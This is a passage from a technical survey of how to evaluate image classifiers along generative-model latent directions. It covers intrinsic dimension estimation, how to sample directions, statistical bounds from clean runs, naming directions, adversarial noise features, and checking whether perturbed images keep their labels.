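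Tests on artificial manifolds suggest that such disagreements come largely from the estimators. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, used manifolds of 900 dimensions in a space of 3,072. Local PCA, a neighbour-based method, found only about nine dimensions, an error of 891. The method of Stanczuk and colleagues counted almost all 3,072 dimensions as tangent, an error of 2,171. FLIPD, which infers the dimension from how the density changes as noise increases, was off by 8 on one manifold and by 783 on another. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, point out that the original proof for FLIPD covered only flat manifolds. Osada's own method, which counts the directions in which the log-density has almost no curvature, was off by 12 and 19.

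An evaluator can't safely take k, the number of directions to sample, from a published estimate. A generator with 128 latent variables, for example, has at most 128 tangent directions at each image, and the singular values of its Jacobian show how many of these visibly change the image. It makes sense to report k and to repeat part of the test with twice as many directions.

### What "uniform" means

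Drawing latent directions uniformly spreads the image changes unevenly. Suppose a generator has three latent directions with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1. A random latent step has on average a third of its squared length along each direction. The average squared image changes are in the ratio 100 : 1 : 0.01, so the first direction accounts for 99.0% of the total, the second for 0.99%, and the third for about 0.01%.

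Real generators are similarly lopsided. Wang and Ponce found that 99% of the squared LPIPS change came from 29 of the 128 latent directions that don't encode the class in BigGAN, and from 7 of 512 in a StyleGAN2 model of faces. StyleGAN2 also has a second latent space, which it computes from the first before drawing the image, and 153 directions were needed there. So two evaluators could both sample "uniformly" from the same model and run very different tests.

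The imbalance is hard to notice because any random direction mixes strong and weak ones, so nearly all random directions change the image at a similar speed. In n dimensions, the variance of that speed (measured as squared image change) is only 2/(n + 2) times the variance among the main axes. A few trial steps may therefore make the space look even when the speeds along those axes differ by several orders of magnitude.

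To equalise the image changes, write the latent step as ζ = a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k. The squared change in the image is then

‖Jζ‖² = σ₁²a₁² + … + σ_k²a_k²

Draw a vector c uniformly from the unit sphere in k dimensions and set aᵢ = t·cᵢ/σᵢ. The singular values cancel, which leaves

‖Jζ‖² = t²(c₁² + … + c_k²) = t²

Every draw now moves the image by t, and each direction has an expected share of 1/k. In the example with t = 1, the latent steps are up to 0.1, 1 and 10 along the three directions.

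A latent step of 10 may land far outside the region where the generator learned to produce realistic images, and the linear approximation may fail well before that. The evaluator should drop directions whose singular values fall below a stated threshold and report how many were dropped. In an experiment by Wang and Ponce, only 48.5% of participants noticed any change along the ten weakest directions. Dropping them therefore removes little that people can see, although some of them might still change a classifier's output.

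The calculations above measure change by pixel distance, which exaggerates small shifts of the image. To use a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, the evaluator replaces J with the Jacobian of the network responses that LPIPS compares. If the three singular values were then 2, 1 and 0.5, the corresponding directions would account for 76%, 19% and 5% of the squared change under uniform latent sampling, and the steps needed to equalise the change would differ by a factor of 4 instead of 100.

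The choice of distance measure may matter less in practice. On three image GANs, Wang and Ponce found that largely the same directions were strong under pixel distance, LPIPS and a third measure. The scales differed, so t needs a new value for each measure. LPIPS has the drawback of being built on a neural network. If the classifier under test is oversensitive to the same patterns as that network, LPIPS will score those changes as large, and the test will take smaller steps in those directions.

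The starting images can also be unevenly distributed if the evaluator generates them instead of using photographs. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes MaGNET, a method that samples latent vectors more often where the generator stretches latent space more, so that the images are uniform on the generator's manifold. On a face generator, this produced 41% more male faces. The method doesn't balance directions, because it adjusts only for changes in volume. Singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 change the volume by a factor of 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1, the same as no stretching at all.

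### Random directions, subspaces and the worst case

A random direction rarely comes close to the worst one. In a 40-dimensional tangent space, the squared cosines between a random direction and 40 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/40. The typical cosine with the worst direction is therefore √(1/40), or about 0.16, which corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees.

A random ten-dimensional subspace does better, capturing on average 10/40, or a quarter, of the gradient's squared length. The worst direction inside it therefore typically has a cosine of about 0.5 with the worst direction overall. Sampling single directions would take hundreds of draws to get about as close.

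Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out what this means for the distance to a failure. Let r be the distance from the image to the classifier's decision boundary in the worst direction. If the boundary is flat, a direction with cosine ρ reaches it at distance r/ρ. In a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the nearest failure is then typically at

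r × √(d/m)

They proved a similar result for boundaries with small curvature. They also tested the formula on four networks, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter as many dimensions as pixel space. The average distances were within 10% of the prediction. Those subspaces were chosen at random from pixel space, so the formula may fit less well on an image manifold, and the evaluator should check it with a few searches of the full tangent space.

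Consider an image with r = 1 in a flat, 40-dimensional tangent space with a flat decision boundary. The three kinds of test find a failure with these probabilities:

| Step size t | One random direction, both ways | Random 10-dimensional subspace | Full tangent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09% | 47% | 100% |
| 3 | 3% | 95% | 100% |

Testing random directions measures how well the classifier handles ordinary variation. The full search measures the worst case, but it may return nearly the same failure every time. Searching in sampled subspaces is a compromise between the two. Each sampled subspace excludes part of the worst direction, which directs the search toward other failures and helps show how widespread they are.

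How well this works depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension, which is uncertain. If the manifold has 400 tangent dimensions instead of 40, a ten-dimensional subspace captures only 2.5% of the gradient's squared length, and capturing a quarter would take 100 dimensions. The evaluator should therefore report m together with k.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose the test draws n directions independently and finds no failure. If a share p of the distribution fails, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

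(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 300 draws produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate over the distribution is at most 1%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

The bound also does not describe the worst case. In the example with t = 2, only 0.09% of random directions fail, so about three in four runs of 300 directions find no failures. The 1% bound is correct, even though the image has a failure at half the permitted distance.

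The draws also have to be independent. Thirty directions for each of ten photographs make 300 tests, but they cover only ten photographs. To bound the share of photograph-direction pairs that fail, the evaluator should draw a new photograph with each direction. If each draw is a subspace instead of a single direction, the bound applies to the share of subspaces in which the search succeeds.

The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the draws. Suppose the classifier fails whenever the earlier generator, with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, moves the image more than 0.5 units along the third direction. A uniformly drawn latent step of length 1 moves the image at most 0.1 units that way, so all 300 draws pass. With the equalised distribution and t = 1, movement along the third direction is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so about half of the draws fail.

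## Interpreting directions that have no name

When a sampled direction makes a classifier fail, the evaluator records the direction as a list of numbers. An entry might give photograph 412, direction (0.13, −0.08, 0.21, …), distance 0.7, and the answer "fox" for a picture of a dog. A developer can't tell from this entry which photographs to collect for retraining, and a customer can't judge whether the problem will come up in use. To find out, someone has to look at the images and describe what changed.

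A direction is semantic if people can name its effect consistently, as with lighting or pose. Most sampled directions fall short of this in one of three ways:

- A tangent direction can mix several changes that people could name separately. The dog turns its head while the light dims and the grass grows longer.
- A tangent direction can have a single, consistent effect that nobody has a word for, such as a slight change in the texture of every surface.
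- A direction off the manifold can add a faint pattern that looks like static.

### Finding directions that people can name

Randomly chosen tangent directions are nearly always mixtures. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *GANSpace* with cat pictures from StyleGAN2, whose inner latent space has 512 dimensions. They described that space with randomly chosen axes. When they varied eight axes and fixed the other 504, almost nothing in the picture changed. When they fixed those eight and varied the rest, almost everything changed.

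GANSpace replaces the random axes with the principal components of many latent vectors, and lets a person move along each one with a slider and type in a name. Varying the first eight components changed the cat's pose and the camera angle but left its colouring roughly unchanged. In every model that Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 components made large changes to shape or viewpoint. In StyleGAN2, the first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance, and the other 412 made subtle but perceptible changes. Many of the unnamed effects probably come from those 412.

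Even the leading components can be mixtures. On faces, the second component turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers of the generator left a fairly pure rotation. Other mixtures seem to come from the training photographs. For example, the direction that made a car sportier also put it on an open road, as in an advertisement. A name can also be right for some images and wrong for others. The "wrinkles" direction aged adults but did almost nothing to children, and a direction that made pictures bluer could produce winter scenes for one class and night scenes for another.

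Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, look for directions that are easy to tell apart:

1. Start with K candidate directions in the latent space of a trained generator.
2. Draw a random latent vector, one of the directions and a step size, and generate the image before and after the step.
3. Have a second network look at the two images and guess which direction it was and how large the step was.
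4. Adjust both the second network and the directions to improve the guesses, and repeat.

If two directions both mix rotation with lighting, the second network will confuse them, so training pushes them apart. Eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, then looked at each direction's effect on ten images. They marked it as interpretable only if the effect was consistent and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. The results, in per cent, are as follows:

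| | MNIST digits | Anime faces | CelebA faces | BigGAN (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second network identifies the direction: random | 46 | 85 | 60 | 76 |
| Second network identifies the direction: learned | 88 | 99 | 90 | 85 |
| Marked interpretable: random | 6 | 0 | 29 | 19 |
| Marked interpretable: latent coordinates | 0 | 0 | 22 | 66 |
| Marked interpretable: learned | 47 | 26 | 30 | 69 |

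The method helped a great deal on digits and BigGAN but made no real difference on CelebA. On anime faces, a network could identify random directions 85% of the time, so each changed the faces in a characteristic way, yet assessors scored them zero for interpretability. We can't tell how many were mixtures of effects and how many were single effects without a name, because assessors rejected both kinds. Assessors also didn't have to name the effect, so two of them could approve the same direction with different factors in mind.

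*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) compares changes in the generator's internal features instead of in finished images. Its training objective rewards a direction for changing those features similarly for every image and differently from the other directions. Of the 32 directions learned on one class of bird, the bulbul, several carried over to other ImageNet classes, including directions for zoom, rotation and background removal. If the names carry over too, an evaluator can name a direction once and use it for many classes. But the direction that sat the bulbul on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up, so it is worth looking at a few images from each class before reusing a name.

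For diffusion models, ELROND's directions serve the same purpose, although people might describe the changes differently from the vision-language model that checked them.

### Why no basis is natural

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no algorithm, however good, can identify the true factors behind a set of images from the images alone. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers follows one factor. In any model with at least two independent latent factors, there are infinitely many ways to remix the factors so that every new number depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays exactly the same. A decoder that first undoes the remixing will generate the same images with the same probabilities.

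Suppose a generator draws digits from two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ for slant and z₂ for thickness. Define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The numbers a and b are also independent and standard normal, and a generator controlled by them can draw exactly the same digits. Raising a makes a digit both more slanted and thicker. No collection of digits, however large, provides evidence for using slant and thickness rather than a and b.

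Suppose a classifier fails whenever z₁ + z₂ is greater than 2. Its failure rate is 7.9% in either description, but the breakdown of failures by direction depends on which description is used. An evaluator who varies one number at a time, starting from the average digit, finds failures beyond 2 along both slant and thickness in the first description. In the second, the same evaluator finds failures beyond 1.4 along a and none along b.

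Locatello and colleagues conclude that every disentanglement method needs assumptions about the model and the data. They leave open whether disentanglement can work in practice, since real images may have structure that a method can exploit. To see how well existing assumptions work, they trained over 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

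The directions found therefore depend on the assumptions built into each method. PCA favours directions with large variance, Voynov and Babenko's method favours directions that are easy to tell apart, and the singular vectors of the generator's Jacobian depend on how the evaluator measures distance between images. The generator's design can also favour a particular basis. BigGAN's own coordinates scored 66% with the assessors, compared with 19% for random directions, probably because that version of BigGAN feeds different coordinates into different layers.

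Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent directions, a stricter requirement than the uncorrelated directions PCA finds. It can't distinguish between the two descriptions of the digits, because independent standard normal numbers stay independent under any rotation. But ICA can recover the factors if they aren't normally distributed and mix only linearly. Härkönen and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's inner latent space is clearly not normally distributed. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) reports that replacing PCA with ICA in GANSpace gives better and less entangled edits. The independent components may still not match the words people use.

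Once some directions have names, the evaluator can use them to split a mixed direction into named parts and a remainder. Suppose a failing direction moves the image by 10 units, of which 6 are along "head turns" and 5 along "light dims". If the two are at right angles, the remainder is √(100 − 36 − 25), or about 6.2 units. The evaluator then applies the parts separately and in combination. If the classifier fails only when the head turns and the light dims together, the evaluator can describe the failure in those terms. If it also fails on the remainder alone, the two names don't explain the failure.

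### Patterns that look like noise

Directions off the data manifold may produce patterns with no visible parts to analyze. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these patterns carry real information about the class that people don't see, so failures along these directions aren't simply glitches.

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker may change each image within a small budget. Suppose the contrast of some fine pattern averages +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each class. Its sign gives the right answer for 97.7% of images, but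 a change of 0.2, far too small to see, makes a typical dog look like a typical cat to a classifier that relies on it. A feature with averages of +5 and −5 and a standard deviation of 2.5 is equally accurate, and ordinary training rewards the two equally, but an attacker would have to change the second by 10 to make a typical dog look like a typical cat.

In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a randomly chosen target class, perturbed it slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and used the target as its new label. To a person, the dataset looks almost entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harder version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs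 might be labelled as cats. A network that learned from what people see would then misclassify the test images, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

This is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. It doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues mention constructed examples that don't. The broader account is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues against it, but agrees that these patterns look like noise to people.

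Some of the noise may be fragments of things people can name. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give a dog's nose and a cat's whiskers as possible examples. They repeated the harder version of the experiment but tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only features an adversarially trained network uses. If the hidden patterns had nothing to do with visible ones, accuracy should have been below chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it was 22% to 24%, about twice the chance rate. On CIFAR-10 it was only 11% to 14%, so the overlap there may be small.

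Classifiers appear to depend heavily on such directions. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) looked for the pixel directions along which a network's decision boundary curves most. In many cases, a fairly small number of these directions carried almost all the information the network used, and standard attacks moved images along the same directions. Most looked like low-level patterns with no obvious link to their class. One, which Jetley and colleagues describe as "stray gashes", changed the predicted class from bird to frog whether they added or subtracted it.

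They also tested whether a developer could remove the vulnerable directions. Shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again cut an attack's success rate on the network AlexNet from 100% to 32.8%, while accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 55.8%. But making the same perturbations ten times stronger, which left them still barely visible, raised the success rate to 97.7%. Shrinking the photographs to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by almost ten points, and the stronger perturbations still succeeded 88.3% of the time. Retraining works much better than this kind of filtering, as the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks show.

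An evaluator can still name a noise-like direction by its effect on the classifier. A name like "towards frog" describes the error rather than the pattern, and it may hold for many photographs. Jetley and colleagues found that the network's response to a given pattern had much the same shape from one image to the next.

People are slightly sensitive to these patterns too. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed 389 participants two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, one perturbation pushed neural networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had unlimited time to choose the more cat-like version or, in other trials, the more truck-like one. With changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, they chose the version perturbed towards the class in question on 52%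 of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations selected that version on 85.3% of trials.

The human effect is statistically reliable but tiny, and participants made few mistakes classifying single altered images, even with changes of 16 levels. In a related experiment, people responded more to perturbations from a type of network whose patterns contained stronger edges. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can also anticipate how a machine will label a wide range of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. Those images were often far less subtle, and Veerabadran and colleagues cite a critique that found the agreement weak and dependent on the choice of images. The boundary between semantic and noise-like directions is therefore gradual, but a two-point bias is too small to justify naming a direction.

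The number of noise-like directions is also a problem. Salvatore and colleagues start from random static and change it until a network is more than 90% confident that it shows, say, a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how widely the results spread, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal components. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if it is equal in all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class scored about 10. (The paper's headline compares 3,060 with about 20, but the 20 is the nearest-neighbour estimate, and that method gave at least 500 for the network.) On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs.

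Salvatore and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between machine and human perception, but they took measurements only on photographs and did not test people. A cat photograph with a little static added still looks like a cat, so the set of images that people would call cats also extends in every pixel direction, though perhaps not very far. The search also starts from static, which already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. The safest conclusion is that almost any patch of static is close to an image that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat".

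The starting point can't explain everything, because the same procedure gave only about 250 for the most robust networks. A few classes had even lower values, such as 80 for deer, and some of their results were recognisable animals. Making a network more robust may therefore also make it possible to describe more of its failures. An ordinary network has far too many noise-like directions to describe one by one.

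### Whether a test needs names

Measuring a failure rate doesn't require interpreting the directions. The 1% bound from 300 draws without a failure holds whether or not anyone can describe the directions. The evaluator can also compare two classifiers on the same draws without interpreting the directions, and a developer can retrain a classifier on the images it got wrong.

Testing only directions that people can name can bias the sample. Of the random BigGAN directions that Voynov and Babenko's assessors found interpretable, 84% changed the geometry, and all of those were zooms. A test that kept only the interpretable directions would mostly test zoom. Names can also mislead. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on features people can't see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, an evaluator might report that a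 classifier fails when fur gets darker, although it is responding to a faint pattern that the generator adds along with the darkening.

A failure rate alone doesn't show which failures matter. Suppose two classifiers for a doorbell camera each fail on 4% of draws, one when the scene gets darker and the other when the weave of people's clothing becomes slightly coarser. The first will fail every evening. The developer can fix it by training on night-time photographs or adding a brighter lamp, and the buyer can understand the risk without knowing about latent spaces.

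Part of this judgement is possible without a name. The evaluator can encode photographs from the camera's actual location, measure how far each one lies along the failing direction, and compare the classifier's accuracy at the two ends. If many photographs lie at the bad end and accuracy is low there, the failure matters, whatever we call it. Voynov and Babenko propose a related check on whether a direction exists in real images at all:

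1. Generate images shifted forwards and backwards along the direction, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
2. Use it to sort real photographs into the same two groups.
3. Train a new classifier on the sorted photographs, and see whether it can separate the generated images.

High accuracy suggests that real photographs vary in the same way. Low accuracy suggests a mixture or an artefact of the generator.

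The risk from a noise-like direction depends less on the photographs than on who can alter the pixels. A precise pattern of static is very unlikely to arise by accident, so it is a serious problem if strangers can upload files but a much smaller one if the images go straight from a sealed camera to the classifier.

The evaluator should sample and score directions without regard to whether they have names, and try to interpret the failures afterwards. Names are most useful for judging how much harm a failure could do and for choosing a repair. Failures that nobody can name should stay in the report, each with a strip of example images, the error it causes and how often it occurs in real photographs.

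### Checking a proposed name

Even after this filtering, there may be hundreds of directions to describe. A vision-language model can suggest names quickly, but it will usually produce a fluent description whether or not there is one to be had. The evaluator can check its suggestions with people as follows:

1. For each failing direction, generate strips of images that show a range of steps, starting from about twenty photographs.
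2. Give half of the strips to the model and ask for one short description of what changes in all of them.
3. Show people the other half, and ask them to pick that description from a list with three wrong ones taken from other directions.
4. Mix in some directions with known effects, such as a plain change of brightness, and some random ones. People should agree on the known effects and mostly fail to agree on the random ones.
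5. Make the named change by other means, such as a photo editor or a renderer, and test the classifier again.

If 20 people each guess among four descriptions, the chance that ten or more pick the right one is 1.4%. That is low for one direction, but among 100 directions with meaningless names, we would expect one or two to pass. The wrong options should also be plausible. If the choice is between "the light dims" and three descriptions of hairstyles, people can pick the right one even if the name isn't very accurate.

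A second group should describe some of the strips without seeing any suggestions, because multiple choice can't show whether most people would have chosen a different word. If half the group writes "older" and half writes "more tired", the direction probably mixes the two, or the name is too narrow.

A further safeguard comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who showed people the same pair of images with two different questions and checked that the answers changed with the question. If people choose the same image as both "darker" and "older", they may just be choosing the one that looks more altered.

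The final step is to make the same change by other means, which tests whether the name explains the failure. If a classifier fails along a direction that everyone calls "darker" but still classifies the same photographs accurately when a photo editor darkens them by the same amount, darkness alone isn't the cause. The evaluator should then report the name as a description of what people see and say that the cause is still unknown.

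## Checking that perturbed images keep their label

A failure along a perturbation direction counts only if the perturbed image still belongs to its original class, a property called label validity. This requirement applies whether or not anyone can name the direction. If moving along the image manifold turns a handwritten 5 into a 6 and the classifier predicts "6", the test records an error even though the prediction is correct.

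This is less of a problem in a small Lp ball, because turning a 5 into a 6 usually requires large changes to some pixels. The manifold contains the 5s, the 6s and the plausible shapes in between, so a search for images that raise the classifier's loss can easily end at one of the in-between shapes.

For an original class y and an altered image x̃, the condition that Stutz and colleagues set for on-manifold adversarial examples is

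p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

If 70% of the people who drew a particular shape meant a 5 and 30% meant a 6, the shape's label is 5. Nobody can compute these probabilities for real data. The exact same image hardly ever occurs twice, so there are no frequencies to count, and estimating the probabilities from similar images is the task the classifier was trained to do.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that measuring how far the image has moved doesn't avoid the problem. If some distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything, since each new image could take the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a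 perfect classifier, and all the practical checks are approximations.

### Step limits and class-conditional generators

The check that takes the least compute is a limit on the size of the latent step, but the largest safe step differs from image to image. A neat 5 might still be a 5 after a step of 1, while a 5 whose lower curve almost closes might become a 6 after a step of 0.1. A limit small enough to keep the second image's label would hardly test the classifier on the first.

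A class-conditional generator receives the intended class along with the latent vector, so it should produce only images of that class. Stutz and colleagues use a separate generator for each class for the same purpose. Such generators can still produce images of the wrong class, and classes can also overlap. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) object that some handwritten 1s and 7s are indistinguishable, so even a perfect generator of 7s can produce an image that people read as a 1.

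Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, measured how much this matters. They trained a class-conditional VAE on MNIST and drew digits at random until a classifier had disagreed with the intended label 1,000 times. This took 300,256 digits and about six minutes. A manual inspection, at 1.7 seconds per image, confirmed 663 of the 1,000 errors. The other 337 images were too confusing even for people or had the wrong label. The measured error rate changes accordingly:

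- before inspection: 1,000 / 300,256 = 0.33%
- after inspection: 663 / 300,256 = 0.22%

A third of the apparent errors came from the generator, and this share would grow with a better classifier. If another classifier made half as many genuine errors but still disagreed with the same 337 labels, its error rate would be 0.22% before inspection and 0.11% after.

A search for difficult images makes the problem worse. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, compared random sampling with a search for images on which the classifier was uncertain. Each run stopped at 1,000 apparent errors:

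| Dataset and method | Images generated | Errors confirmed | Rate before inspection | Rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 300,256 | 663 | 0.33% | 0.22% |
| MNIST, search | 3,324 | 310 | 30.1% | 9.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 12,128 | 687 | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, search | 3,617 | 542 | 27.6% | 15.0% |

On MNIST, the search raised the share of invalid errors from 34% to 69%, even though it also rewarded latent vectors near the centre of the latent space, where images tend to be more realistic. A classifier is often uncertain because the image itself is ambiguous. Byun and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 and photographs of runways, but their generator couldn't produce reliable images of either.

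### Human raters

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) made the largest comparison of human and automated checks on images from several test generators. They ran five generators on MNIST and SVHN (small photographs of house numbers), and four of the five on ImageNet. Every image started as a 5 or a pizza, and every final image fooled the classifier. Two people from a pool of 220 then chose a class for each image or answered that it showed none.

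Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can confidently assign it any class in the task. This is weaker than label validity, since a 5 that has become a perfect 6 is still valid by their definition. The difference was large on SVHN, where raters found 81% of the images valid on average, but only 38% of the valid ones still showed the original digit.

Sinvad, a tool that changes one latent number at a time, did especially badly on SVHN. The two raters agreed about whether 74 of its 100 images were valid and accepted 67 of those, but only about six of the accepted images still showed a 5. Someone who trusted the original labels would have reported 100 errors. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad probably did badly because it doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training.

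Some of the changed labels may be the raters' own mistakes. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, and its images kept their label 99% of the time on MNIST but 50% of the time on SVHN. Perhaps people misread many of SVHN's small, blurry house numbers even without an attack. Showing raters some unaltered images as well would reveal how often this happens.

Diffusion models have not solved the problem. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same latent search with a VAE, a class-conditional GAN and a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, and had 364 people rate the results. From their counts for the larger of two step sizes, we can calculate the share of apparent errors that raters confirmed as valid images of the original class:

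| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| SVHN | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60% | 44% | 86% |

Stable Diffusion was the best of the three on CIFAR-10 and pizzas but the worst on digits, perhaps because it was trained mainly on colour pictures. Its prompt named the intended class, but the prompt was given less weight during the search than when generating the starting images, which may have caused some images to lose their label. The VAE's ImageNet figures are based on only 14 teddy bears and 25 pizzas.

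The smaller step size didn't reliably help. With Stable Diffusion on CIFAR-10, 62% of the valid images kept their label at the smaller step and 69% at the larger one. But these were only starting sizes, and the search doubled the step whenever it stopped making progress, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a strict limit on the total distance.

Ordinary raters may not be able to judge the labels of specialised images. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, studied photographs of Korean power lines that a diffusion model had edited to show rain, fog or snow. Two trained labellers could spot unrealistic pictures but couldn't tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked, so company experts checked every image the labellers had accepted. The researchers had already dropped about 13% of the images because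 the labellers disagreed, and only 54.2% of the rest were valid.

### A second model as judge

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automated validators. Each uses a VAE trained on the classifier's training images and rejects an image if the VAE reconstructs it poorly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their results matched people's judgement of validity 78% of the time.

That figure overstates how well the validators work, because people accepted most of the images, and a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. On ImageNet, both validators did accept everything, including images that people saw as meaningless patchworks. On MNIST, they rejected many readable digits because the background wasn't completely black. The validators also don't check whether an image still shows its original class. Both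 accepted all 100 of Sinvad's house numbers, though few still showed a 5.

Ghobari and colleagues get better results by combining a model with people. The model compares the original and altered images using 13 measures of similarity, refers uncertain cases to a person, and learns from the answers. People had to label 19.5% of the power-line images and 48.8% of a set of altered CIFAR-10 images to reach 96% accuracy, and 43% and 82.1% to reach 99%.

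These accuracies count the human answers as correct. At the 96% level, the judge was right on about 95% of the power-line images and 92% of the CIFAR-10 images that it decided alone. The power-line test also left out the images the labellers had disagreed on, which were probably among the hardest.

Another classifier could check directly whether a perturbed image still belongs to its original class, but it may share the tested classifier's weaknesses. Alcorn and colleagues ran two other classifiers on Inception-v3's most confident mistakes, and both misclassified nearly all of the images. If a tester had used either one to check labels, it would have rejected these genuine errors as images whose class had changed. A second classifier is therefore safer for choosing which images people should review first than for discarding failures.

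### Labels that software can recompute

Kindermans and Staats avoid judges with Squiggles, a dataset of drawn curves where the task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. Software turns a latent vector into 100 points, joins them with straight lines, checks for crossings and draws the image. It can recompute the label after each attack on the latent vector, so if the attack changes whether the curve crosses itself, the classifier isn't marked wrong for changing its answer.

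A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million curves classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. PGD attacks in latent space, run at nine step sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8, lowered accuracy only to 94.8% at the most damaging size, 0.075. Larger steps changed more of the true labels, but they also tended to produce curves that were easier to classify. A barely visible pixel attack reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

Most of the remaining errors were on curves that were hard to classify. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each curve was from the nearest change of label. About 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 of a change, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. The curves it misclassified after a latent attack were also closer than average, and many looked ambiguous to people. Even the smallest step in the experiment could change the label of some curves, so one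 step limit can't suit every image.

Recomputing labels does not ensure that the correct label is visible in the image. Two lines can cross within a single pixel, for example, and no person or classifier could reliably tell this from a near miss. Doubling the resolution to 120 × 120 pixels raised accuracy under the strongest latent attack to 98.62%, which suggests that some of the earlier errors came from missing detail.

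It isn't clear how far the result carries over to photographs. No formula determines whether a photograph shows a cat, and few datasets have 66 million accurately labelled images. The experiment does show that a latent attack with correct labels can find far fewer errors than a pixel attack on the same network.

### Correct labels that change while the answer stays the same

All these checks start from images for which the classifier's prediction differed from the original label. Tramèr and colleagues study the opposite error, in which a small change to an image alters its true label but not the classifier's prediction. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example.

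One study tested whether small perturbations can change the digit people see in an MNIST image. Its automatic method took an image, found the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the first towards the second within an L∞ budget. The study also included images edited by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With grey values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and hand editing on 88%. At 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, the figures were 21% and 26%. Even an Lp ball doesn't guarantee that images keep their label unless it is small enough for the task.

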